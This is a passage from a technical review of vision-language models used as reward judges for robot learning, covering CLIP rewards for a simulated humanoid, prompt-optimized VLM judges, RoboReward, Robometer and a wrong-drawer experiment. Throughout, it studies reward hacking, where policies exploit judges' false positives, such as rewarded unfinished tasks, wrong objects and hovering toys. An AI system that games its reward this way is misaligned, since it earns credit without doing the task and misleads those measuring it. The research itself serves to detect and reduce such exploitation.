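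The most precise measurements of shared errors come from text alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged text, and their errors had an average correlation of .39. By the earlier formula for averaged errors, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also about text, found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture, or when they were more accurate. Better judges may therefore be less useful as checks on one another, but whether this holds for images is an open question.

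In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a weighted vote of 17 VLMs answered 86.7% of questions about photographs correctly, barely more than the best single model's 86.3%. Choosing the right model for each question would have given 95.1%, so the models had different strengths that voting made little use of. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was usually right. The paper attributes this to related models repeating the same error, and five of the 17 belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family.

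Three recent image reward models build on the Qwen-VL family: HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL, ArtifactReward on Qwen2.5-VL, and HPSv3++ on Qwen3-VL. Using them together may therefore add less protection than one would expect from their different purposes. One could test this directly by giving all three the same flawed images and counting how often they err together. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison of two robot reward models and found an error that both shared.

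## A simulated humanoid trained on CLIP similarity

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP's similarity score as the only reward for a simulated humanoid robot. The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, each from a one-sentence description. They found little sign of reward hacking. The results for the other three poses are harder to interpret.

### From a sentence to a reward

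Let s be CLIP's vector for the image at a given time step and g its vector for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity, which serves as the reward, is then

r = s · g.

Much of the image's vector has nothing to do with the pose, since the floor, the background and the robot's colour all affect it. *Goal-baseline regularization* reduces their influence with a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot" when the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling". If b is the neutral sentence's vector, the line through b and g represents the change from the neutral description to the goal. The reward becomes

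r = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²,

where proj(s) is the point on that line closest to s, and α sets the strength of the regularization from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the formula gives the plain similarity again, because s and g have length 1.

The effect is easier to see after splitting s into two parts. Let t be the position of proj(s) along the line, with 0 at b and 1 at g, and let d be the distance from s to the line. Then

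r = 1 − ½ [ (1 − t)² · ‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)² · d² ].

The first term in the brackets measures progress from the neutral description toward the goal, and the second measures everything else about the image. At α = .5, the second term keeps a quarter of its weight, and at α = 1 it disappears. Removing it is risky because the difference between two sentences may not capture everything that matters about a pose. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. But no value of α can add information that CLIP lacks, so two poses that give the same image vector get the same reward.

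### Eight poses and one rater

No ready-made formula measures how well a humanoid holds a pose such as the lotus position, so one author judged the results by eye. For each pose, the researchers trained with four random seeds and picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. The author then watched 100 episodes of 100 steps each and estimated, to the nearest quarter, how much of each episode the humanoid spent in the pose. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

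| Pose | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees on the floor and outwards, feet inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | Upright without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Splits | Side splits with legs stretched on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing, hands on the hips and not the chest | 64% |
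| Standing on one leg | In balance, with only one leg touching the floor | 0% |
| Arms crossed | Standing, arms crossed and not merely hands touching | 0% |

These policies were trained on the plain CLIP similarity, without regularization. Each rate describes only the policy with the highest CLIP reward, so 100% doesn't mean that all four training runs succeeded. In one respect, this selection strengthens the evidence against reward hacking, because the policy with the highest reward would be the most likely to adopt any wrong posture that CLIP overrated. For five poses, that policy did what the sentence described.

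The only rater had an interest in the outcome, which weakens the evidence. Kneeling and the splits are easy to recognise, and the researchers published videos, so a large error there is unlikely. The 64% is less certain because it depends on finer judgments about where the hands are.

### Why some poses failed

A humanoid can fail to learn a pose because CLIP scores a wrong posture at least as highly as the right one, because the scores differ too little to guide training, or because the algorithm can't find or hold the right pose even though CLIP scores it higher. Comparing CLIP's scores for images of the correct pose and the learned pose would help to separate these explanations. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't publish this comparison for the failed poses, so their diagnoses are partly guesswork.

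The humanoid often fell over after reaching its position, even in the successful poses. In an online discussion, the researchers attributed this to weak policy optimization, because the CLIP reward typically dropped when the humanoid fell. Falling therefore can't have been a way of exploiting CLIP. The researchers also found that starting with short episodes and gradually lengthening them reduced the falls, but they left this out of the final experiments to show what standard algorithms could do.

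The humanoid's failure to stand on one leg may be due to the simulator. It has round feet, and the researchers suspect that balancing on one of them is very hard or even impossible. In *VLM-RM*, a summary of the work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add that the humanoid could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms. If CLIP's score rose at those moments, the difficulty lay in holding the pose; otherwise, holding it earned no extra reward.

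Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that the humanoid failed to learn them because CLIP can't distinguish such small differences. This is plausible, since CLIP is poor at recognizing the position of objects. The prompt for crossed arms was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", so a humanoid that only stands already matches half of it. As the humanoid learns to stand, its reward should rise while its success rate stays at zero.

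That would look like reward hacking, but standing is part of the task and deserves some credit. A stronger sign of exploitation would be a near miss, such as hands touching in front of the chest, that scored at least as highly as crossed arms and became more common during training. The rating rules exclude hands that touch without crossing and hands on the chest instead of the hips, which suggests the rater had seen such near misses. Without counts or scores, a reward that was too flat remains the more likely explanation.

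Training can fail when the reward is nearly flat, even if the correct pose scores slightly higher. Under the exponential tilt, a lead of .01 at an optimization pressure of 10 raises the ratio of correct poses to near misses by only about 10%. With regularization at α = .2, the three difficult poses came out about the same as without it, and higher values of α made them worse. Rocamonde and colleagues note that regularization may have improved the reward too little to affect the trained policies.

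### Realistic textures

The problem was easier to diagnose in MountainCar, a simpler task whose true reward is known. In this standard reinforcement learning test, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". CLIP's reward was highest at roughly the right place, but it varied so irregularly along the way that the researchers couldn't train a successful policy.

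They then added realistic textures to the mountain and the car. Together with regularization, this made the reward rise smoothly toward the peak, and for most values of α the trained car succeeded every time. The original policy therefore failed because the uneven reward kept it from learning to reach the maximum, which was near the flag, and not because it exploited the reward.

The researchers also trained a policy on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and it succeeded without any change to the textures. They first had to remove the rule that ends an episode when the pole drops. Under that rule, longer episodes would earn more, so any positive reward would teach the policy to balance, and its success would not be evidence about CLIP.

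Textures made a large difference to the humanoid too. With the simulator's original appearance, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downward raised it to 100%. The researchers suspect that realistic scenes work better because they look more like the photographs CLIP learned from.

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* that in set-ups like this, the policy acts on the simulator's internal state and only the reward depends on the image. New colours therefore leave the humanoid's task and inputs unchanged, which suggests that the reward caused the low rate. But Rocamonde and colleagues don't describe what the humanoid did in the other 64% of episodes. It may have found a posture that CLIP scored too highly, or it may have learned little from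 a confusing reward.

### The size of the CLIP model

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, gave a success rate of 100% over two random seeds. The three smaller models, including the second-largest, ViT-H-14, all gave 0%.

The researchers also tested how well each model's reward matched an author's labels on a fixed set of images. They used the *EPIC distance*, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. When the true reward is 1 for the correct pose and 0 otherwise, it simplifies to

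D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the labels. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and about .71 for no correlation. It improved steadily with the size of the model, with no jump to match the sudden change in success. The offline test ranked the models sensibly but couldn't predict which of them would be good enough for training.

All the images in this test came from a policy trained with the largest model. They included correct and incorrect postures, but not necessarily those that a smaller model's errors would encourage, so a smaller model could have looked safer on these images than it was in training.

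Lindner and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models produced some behaviour that "looked like reward hacking", and that it disappeared with bigger models. They don't describe the behaviour or report the rewards it earned. If the CLIP reward rose in the runs with a 0% success rate, exploitation could explain at least some of those failures, but the published results include only the success rates and the offline comparison, so readers can't check whether it rose.

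Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that such rewards are "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". For the humanoid, their evidence on size comes from a single pose. Even the largest model had a 0% success rate for crossed arms, so whether a model is large enough depends on the pose. They leave robustness under stronger optimization to future work and call for independent monitoring of policies trained this way.

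Later comparisons don't always test the claim. *MVR* (2026), which proposes a reward based on videos from several cameras, includes the 2023 method as a baseline but runs it with ViT-H-14, one of the sizes that failed at kneeling. Its results can't show how well the largest CLIP model would do. A newer type of VLM isn't necessarily robust either. Gumbsch and colleagues saw a policy exploit a chat VLM's false positives.

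### Comparisons with the true reward

Soon after the humanoid experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind tested CLIP rewards on tasks where the simulator could measure success. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained policies to find, lift and place objects in a virtual house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Instead of using the similarity directly, they compared the goal with a set of other possible goals:

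p = exp(s · g/T) / Σ exp(s · g′/T),

where the sum runs over all the goals g′ in the set, including g, and T is a scaling constant. The reward was 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ended the episode. If some feature of the image raises its similarity to every goal by the same amount, p doesn't change. This removes some irrelevant information, much as goal-baseline regularization does, but it requires a list of alternative goals.

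The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward, although a systematic gap remained. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. This is better evidence than the humanoid ratings because the simulator measured the outcome. It doesn't rule out a later fall in the true reward, or one kind of failure becoming more common while overall success improved. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. They measured the CLIP reward during training but the true reward on separate tasks, so unfamiliar goals could account for part of the gap.

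Increasing CLIP's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters helped here as well, making the reward more accurate on recorded episodes and producing policies with higher true reward. For the phone tasks, a description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than an instruction, such as "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because image captions usually describe what a picture shows.

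Giving the reward only once may also have limited the damage from errors. The humanoid earned a reward at every step, so it would have been rewarded repeatedly for holding a posture that CLIP overrated. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), whose experiments confirmed that false positives do more harm than false negatives, proposes a single reward, given only when the similarity passes a high threshold.

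### Attempts to repair the reward

By 2026, researchers were still using CLIP as a reward but often adding corrections. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) score each image as 0.7 times its similarity to the goal sentence, minus a penalty of 0.3 times its similarity to the first image of the episode. They tested this score on four frames from each of six successful simulated episodes. It rose clearly in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, and between the first and last frames of all six episodes.

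Small objects caused the most trouble. In one task the robot had to insert a peg about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, while this version of CLIP divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide. The penalty could also introduce a new weakness, because any visible change from the opening scene raises the score, even one unrelated to the task. A test on successful episodes can't reveal this weakness. In training, Zhang and colleagues added their score to a hand-written reward, so their policies never depended on CLIP alone.

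Koussios and colleagues instead adjust CLIP while the policy is learning. Their *structure-aware fine-tuning* needs no true rewards during this stage. It trains added parameters equal to about 0.2% of the model, and the researchers choose one of two training rules for each task.

One rule uses symmetry. A pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as far from upright as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so mirrored images should get the same reward. An upside-down image should get a different one. With r for the reward of the original image, r⁺ for the rewards of equivalent images and r⁻ for the rewards of images that should differ, training minimizes

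½ · std(r, r⁺) − ½ · std(r, r⁻),

where std is the standard deviation. The other rule encourages the reward to change in proportion to the simulator's state, which smooths out sudden jumps like those in MountainCar.

The method brought the CLIP reward closer to the true reward on all four tasks tested. The correlations in this table follow from the EPIC distances by the formula above.

| Task | EPIC distance before | After | Correlation before | After |
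|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | .43 | .28 | .63 | .85 |
| Driving up a hill (MountainCar) | .31 | .23 | .81 | .89 |
| Moving an arm to a target | .34 | .31 | .76 | .80 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | .30 | .26 | .82 | .86 |

Policies also learned faster, though training took roughly twice as long in clock time. Koussios and colleagues conclude that CLIP rewards often fail because they vary inconsistently from image to image, and not only because CLIP misunderstands the scene. The MountainCar result from 2023 fits this explanation. But in the main experiments, the researchers first trained CLIP on the true reward until a policy could partly solve each task, so the table doesn't show results for CLIP as published. In a separate test with a small, unmodified CLIP model, the policy learned CartPole only with the fine-tuning.

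The fine-tuning could not correct a reward model that was fundamentally wrong about the task. The symmetry rule uses a standard deviation, which is the same whichever image scores higher, so training widens the gap between CLIP's scores in whichever direction it already runs. If CLIP scored an upside-down pole above an upright one, the rule would tend to make the error worse. The method therefore suits a noisy reward better than one with a blind spot that a policy has learned to exploit.

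Whether it would help with crossed arms is unknown, because Koussios and colleagues left out the humanoid, for which they had no true reward. Their offline comparison also provides little evidence about exploitation, because none of the images came from a policy trained on CLIP's score. They used random rotations for the cube, and for the other tasks they took half the images from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward.

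The learning curves, which track the true reward during training, are a better check, but they can miss one kind of failure in the arm task. Because current VLMs judge depth poorly, the researchers measured the arm's distance to the target only as seen from above. An arm that stopped directly over the target without reaching it would have counted as a success.

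## Robot arms rewarded for unfinished tasks

A chat VLM can be prompted to judge whether a robot has finished its task, while CLIP's similarity score only approximates that judgment. But the VLM may label the task finished too early. In an experiment that Gumbsch and colleagues published in June 2026, a simulated robot arm received more and more reward from a VLM judge for a task it never completed.

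### A nut that never reaches the peg

In one task from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. Gumbsch and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open chat VLM, as the reward model. After every time step, they gave it the instruction and a few frames of the episode so far, and its output, 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished, was the only reward.

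The learning algorithm was imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), which first trains one policy to copy expert demonstrations, then trains another by reinforcement learning. At each step both policies propose an action, and the arm performs the one with the higher estimated future reward. Because these estimates came from the judge's answers, the arm could abandon a demonstrated action whenever another seemed likely to earn more reward.

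Over five runs with different random seeds, the judge's reward rose while true success, measured by the simulator, stayed at zero. This fits both definitions of reward hacking given so far. The algorithm could do better when trained with true rewards, since policies trained that way peaked at about 60 to 80% success on the MetaWorld tasks in the same study.

The judge often classified a clip as successful when the gripper had merely picked up the nut. On clips from three expert demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg. By these rates, an arm would receive almost nine times as much reward per query in unfinished states as in finished ones. Because the judge was queried at every step, an arm could also hold a pose the judge accepted and collect the reward repeatedly. Gumbsch and colleagues don't describe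 what the trained arm did, so whether it learned to do this is unknown.

### Why false positives usually cost more

The two kinds of error are less different than they seem if they strike at random. With s for the true success rate, a for the share of successes that the judge accepts and b for the share of failures it accepts, the earlier formula for the average reward can be rearranged as

average reward = b + s·(a − b).

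If a judge accepts successes at a constant rate a and failures at a constant rate b, only the difference a − b determines how strongly the reward favors success. A judge that accepts every success and 20% of failures has a difference of 0.8, and so does one that accepts 80% of successes and no failures, so on average both push the policy toward success equally hard.

Success is rare at the start of training. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 episodes succeed. A reward model that misses half of the successes but never rewards a failure gives five rewards, all for real successes. One that recognises every success but also rewards 5% of failures gives about 60 rewards, of which about 50 go to failures. When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, it applies to every action in that episode, and no other reward can correct it if it is wrong. The policy then needs many more episodes before the few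 real successes stand out from the rewarded failures.

The larger difference comes from errors that follow a pattern. If most of those 50 failures show a lifted nut, their updates reinforce lifting, so it becomes more common and b rises. A missed success can't start such a cycle because it doesn't reward any other behavior. False negatives still hurt training if the judge rejects nearly all successes, since the policy then has almost nothing to learn from.

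*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested the two errors separately, using an artificial reward built from a game's true subgoals so that its mistakes could be controlled. One version left out x% of the deserved rewards. Another kept them all but added small one-off rewards at places covering x% of the map. Scores fell further with the added rewards. The comparison isn't quite even, because x% of a map can mean many more errors than x% of a short list of subgoals.

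The researchers also tested VLM rewards based on similarity scores in three games that rarely give rewards themselves. Adding the VLM reward lowered the score in all three. In Minigrid, a navigation task, the score fell from 24.9 to 12.4 with one reward model and to 19.4 with another. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

In the theoretical argument, the VLM's reward is an estimate of the reward still to come. Overestimates raise an upper bound on the policy's shortfall, but underestimates don't. A higher bound allows false positives to do more damage but doesn't guarantee it.

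Their remedy, the single high-threshold reward, also shrinks if the VLM has been recognising the same instruction very often. It raised scores by an average of 67% for one reward model and 22% for the other, though both did worse in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers acknowledge that such sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help a policy explore.

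### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' own remedy, *Demo2Reward*, leaves the VLM unchanged and searches for a better instruction before training starts:

1. A person or a scripted controller records a few successful demonstrations, with a label at each time step for whether the task is finished. The search used three demonstrations per simulated task and ten for a real robot.
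2. A program cuts a demonstration of T steps into T clips. Each starts at the beginning, and each ends one step later than the one before.
3. Another VLM, the meta-critic, receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction.
4. The judge rates all the clips again, and the program keeps the new instruction if it improves the score.
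5. The search repeats this 100 times. Ten separate searches, half with a larger meta-critic, guard against a bad start, and the best instruction stays fixed throughout training.

The score for an instruction is

TNR + 0.01 · TPR,

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Losing every success costs no more than accepting one additional percent of the unfinished clips. An instruction that makes the judge always answer 0 therefore scores 1.00, just short of the maximum of 1.01. Searches that reached such an instruction rarely recovered, which is why Gumbsch and colleagues ran several.

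The table gives the percentage of clips that the judge accepted before and after the search.

| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Nut onto peg (MetaWorld) | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pull box with stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |

For the can and the square nut, the optimized judge missed more successes than the original but produced better policies, even though it rejected 93% of the finished clips for the square nut. This supports the view that false positives do more harm than missed successes, although the rates describe the clips used in the search, and the judge may have behaved differently on the policy's own attempts. For the stick, the original judge had rejected everything, so on clips like these it could not have rewarded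 either wrong behaviour or success.

Gumbsch and colleagues queried the judge only once, at the end of each episode. They also kept episodes running after the task was complete, since ending early would have revealed success to the policy. On four MetaWorld tasks with ten seeds each, Demo2Reward outperformed all the other VLM rewards they tested, with gains in success rate of up to 40%. On a task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, training on Demo2Reward worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Most of the other VLM rewards, including RoboReward, produced almost no successes.

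Gumbsch and colleagues tried simpler changes to the judge: using a model four times as large, showing it the full video, showing it only the final frame, asking it to write out its reasoning, and showing it a demonstration alongside the attempt. None substantially improved the resulting policies, and most made them worse.

A real arm then learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-made reward. Gumbsch and colleagues averaged these results over three runs and counted a success if the gripper ended within 2.5 cm of a target position in each horizontal direction and 3.5 cm in height. They therefore didn't check directly that the lid covered the pot.

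### Failures that good demonstrations leave out

All the unfinished clips come from demonstrations that went on to succeed. They show the arm approaching, grasping and carrying, so they are well suited to correcting a judge that mistakes picking up a nut for placing it. But none shows a nut that has fallen beside the peg, a can in the wrong container or a lid resting at an angle. A policy may produce all of these during training, and an instruction that leads the judge to accept them would lose no score in the search.

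The perfect rejection rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three demonstrations of up to 100 steps give at most 300 clips, and neighbouring clips are almost identical. If 300 clips were independent, finding no errors would suggest a true error rate below about 1%. If the reward model always judged the clips in a demonstration either all correctly or all incorrectly, three demonstrations without an error would be compatible with a rate as high as 63%. The actual upper limit lies between these two figures and applies only to failures like those in the clips.

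Some of the instructions depend on details that have little to do with the task. The one for the coffee mug requires a small green dot near the spout, which is probably the simulator's marker for the goal. One instruction for closing a box is to check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, with no mention of the lid. These cues separate finished from unfinished clips in the demonstrations, but a policy could learn to produce them without doing the task.

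There is no sign that this happened. Policies trained with three different instructions for the same task reached similar true success rates. But Gumbsch and colleagues don't report how often the judge accepted the trained policies' failures, so a smaller problem could have gone unnoticed. They warn that an instruction may overfit its few demonstrations if the visual conditions change, and suggest adding more camera views. Repeating the search with failed attempts from the partly trained policy would address the missing failures more directly.

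### How RoboReward and Robometer learn about failure

Reward models trained on robot data can learn from many more failures, but researchers have to find or make them. Lee and colleagues made RoboReward's artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with new instructions. For the new instructions, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI chat model, described each video and planned several ways it could fall short of a different instruction. A language model then wrote an instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejected sets whose grades didn't fit. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a partial success when the instruction was to place the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure when the instruction was to clean the pot.

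About 7,300 of the 45,000 training episodes came from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests scored by human evaluators, and contained natural failures. Lee and colleagues then trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL to predict the grade, keeping the image encoder frozen. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the 1-to-5 scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

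The grading rules treat releasing an object as a minor requirement. A toy held in the right place can therefore earn 4 out of 5, and a policy might learn to stop there if letting go were difficult. Lee and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, as an alternative. It gave the full 5 points to an attempt that left a toy monkey hovering above a towel and to another that left a drawer closed. When the researchers asked it to describe the monkey video, it answered that the gripper had placed the toy on the towel.

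They also trained a real arm with each reward and tested the resulting policies 20 times per task.

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The errors are consistent with the poor result with Gemini, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether Gemini's reward rose during training or whether hovering became more common. The policy may have exploited Gemini's errors or learned little from its rewards.

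Robometer, which builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, also learns from comparisons, so failed attempts don't have to be graded. Liang and colleagues paired successful attempts with failed ones at the same task, and the model only had to learn which was better. The rewound videos and the videos with the wrong instruction, described earlier, also serve as the worse video in a pair.

Each video contributes eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. On attempts from laboratories outside the training data, a model trained only to predict progress gave successes an average final score just .08 higher than failures. Training on comparisons between successful, mismatched and rewound videos increased the gap to .24, and adding real failed attempts increased it to .32.

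### Wrong objects and early endings

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model by using each to train a real robot arm. They trained with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves a pretrained robot policy unchanged and learns which noise to start its denoising from. The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as successful and ended.

On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward frequently gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. That score ended the attempt before the arm could do the requested task and reinforced the wrong behaviour. RoboReward's training had included instructions that named the wrong object, but those examples were evidently not enough to prevent this.

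False positives do more damage when a reward model can end episodes, because the model is queried many times per attempt and a single error can stop it. If each query had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 50 queries would end about 39% of failed attempts early. Lee and colleagues had trained RoboReward to grade finished episodes, which is easier than deciding when to stop an attempt partway.

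In a task with two stages, where the reward model also determined when to move on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The difference is clear even with only 20 trials per policy. The gap on the one-stage task is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve if both policies were equally good. Robometer's own developers ran both comparisons.

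Reward hacking is a plausible explanation, but Liang and colleagues don't give counts of wrong-object attempts from before and after training. Overall success rose on the one-stage task, so confirming the explanation would require evidence that these attempts also became more common.

### How often judges are wrong

*FailBench* measures how well VLMs recognise failure across 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores .50. The best of 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, scored .77.

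Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact. None exceeded .60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, such as fitting a nut onto a peg. When the evidence was ambiguous, judges tended to predict success, and more reasoning didn't remove this bias. Cropping the video to the region that showed the outcome improved the best judge's performance by only about two percentage points. The judges tested didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, so current judges may do better.

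RoboReward 8B scored .62, below the general-purpose model it was built from, although Lee and colleagues had found it more accurate than that model on their own benchmark. FailBench argues that a judge tested on artificial failures can partly learn to recognise the procedure that made them. This could explain the conflicting results, since RoboReward's training data and Lee and colleagues' benchmark used the same procedure. FailBench did not test Robometer.

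Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the false positive and false negative rates, so it is an imperfect measure of how useful a judge is in training. Demo2Reward lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 87% to 84% on the clips of the can and from 66% to 53% on those of the square nut, yet the policies improved.

Verdicts also depend on the instruction's wording, as the earlier GPT-5.1 example showed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 robot videos with a total of 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, after using three other models to reject rewordings that changed the meaning. In one example, a judge gave the same attempt 1 point when the instruction was to pick a radish and then place it in a bowl, and 5 points when it was to place the radish after picking it.

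The table shows the percentage of videos that a judge rated a failure (1 or 2 points) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. "Goal or action" means rewriting a command as a description of the finished state, or the reverse.

| Judge | Other words | Other sentence structure | Goal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
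| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

Each video had about nine wordings, and a single contradictory grade was enough to count it as inconsistent. Individual rewordings of GPT-5.1's instructions reversed the original verdict in 4 to 10% of cases. RoboReward's stability is encouraging, but the videos come from the same collections as its training data.

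Jeung and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among judges with similar average errors, the less stable ones chose worse attempts. No policy trained on these scores, so the benchmark can't show exploitation. It does help explain why rewriting the instruction was so effective for Demo2Reward. When a judge's answers vary with the wording, a better wording can improve them a lot. The same sensitivity could make an optimized instruction unreliable when conditions change.

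### Asking about a single frame

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) restricts which images the judge receives. The method fine-tunes a video generator on a few expert recordings. At the start of each episode, the generator produces a video of the task being completed from the robot's actual starting position. A small network then compares every camera frame of the real attempt with the last part of that video.

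If no frame is similar enough, the episode gets no success reward, and the program never queries the VLM. Otherwise, the VLM judges the most similar frame by comparing it with the first frame of the episode and the last frame of the generated video, and outputs 1 or 0.

Tests on closing a tap suggest why this helps. With the reference images, the VLM judged all the test images correctly, compared with 42% without them. When the arm's position was close to one in the expert recordings, the VLM recognised every success and every failure. When the arm was far from those positions, the VLM accepted 20% of the successes and was 80% accurate on failures, which implies that it also accepted 20% of the failures. Since its answers were then unrelated to the outcome, leaving such frames out removes a source of false positives and loses little useful information.

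The method did better than five other VLM rewards, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all 12 simulated tasks and all three real ones. These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues or Liang and colleagues, because the policies here started from scratch, while theirs were pretrained.

Selecting the most convincing frame is also risky because an object may pass through the right position and then fall, and a frame from that moment could earn the reward for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues add a bonus at every step for resembling the generated video, because successes are rare early in training. No VLM checks this bonus, so an arm could earn part of the reward by resembling the video without finishing the task.

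## A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open one particular drawer, with a reward that came mainly from Robometer. They counted how often the robot acted on the wrong object before and after training, which Liang and colleagues had not done with RoboReward. After training, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

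### The drawer task

The simulated scene contains a cabinet with three drawers. The upper drawer starts partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". After each episode, a program takes the drawers' positions from the simulator and assigns one of three labels:

- *Success:* the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- *Wrong-object failure:* the task fails, and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further.
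- *Other failure:* any other failed episode. In most of these the robot makes little progress.

In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name, and the requested task fails. The reward models never receive these failure labels.

The robot's controller is a diffusion policy of the kind described earlier, trained on demonstrations without a learned reward. In 512 test episodes, this initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

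Luo and colleagues then trained all 252 million parameters of the denoising network with PPO, in 40 rounds of 126 episodes. Robometer received eight frames from each episode, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. As a control, they trained the same initial policy with the same algorithm and number of episodes, but rewarded true completion. This was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. They trained five times with each reward, using different random seeds.

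### Successes and wrong-object failures rise together

The table gives the change from the initial policy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Where an interval is slightly uneven, the table shows the larger side. The last column counts every episode in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further, including successful ones.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened |
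|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 | +15.0 ± 4.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. If the reward made no difference, a complete separation like this would occur in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five (p = .008). The two groups still did not overlap after three more runs with each reward.

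The two sets of policies also ended about equally far from the initial policy in KL divergence, so the Robometer policies hadn't simply changed more.

The result counts as reward hacking under the wider definition, but the reward curve alone would not have revealed it. Robometer's average score rose by 0.14 in its own runs and by 0.06 in the control runs, where the robot was learning the task properly.

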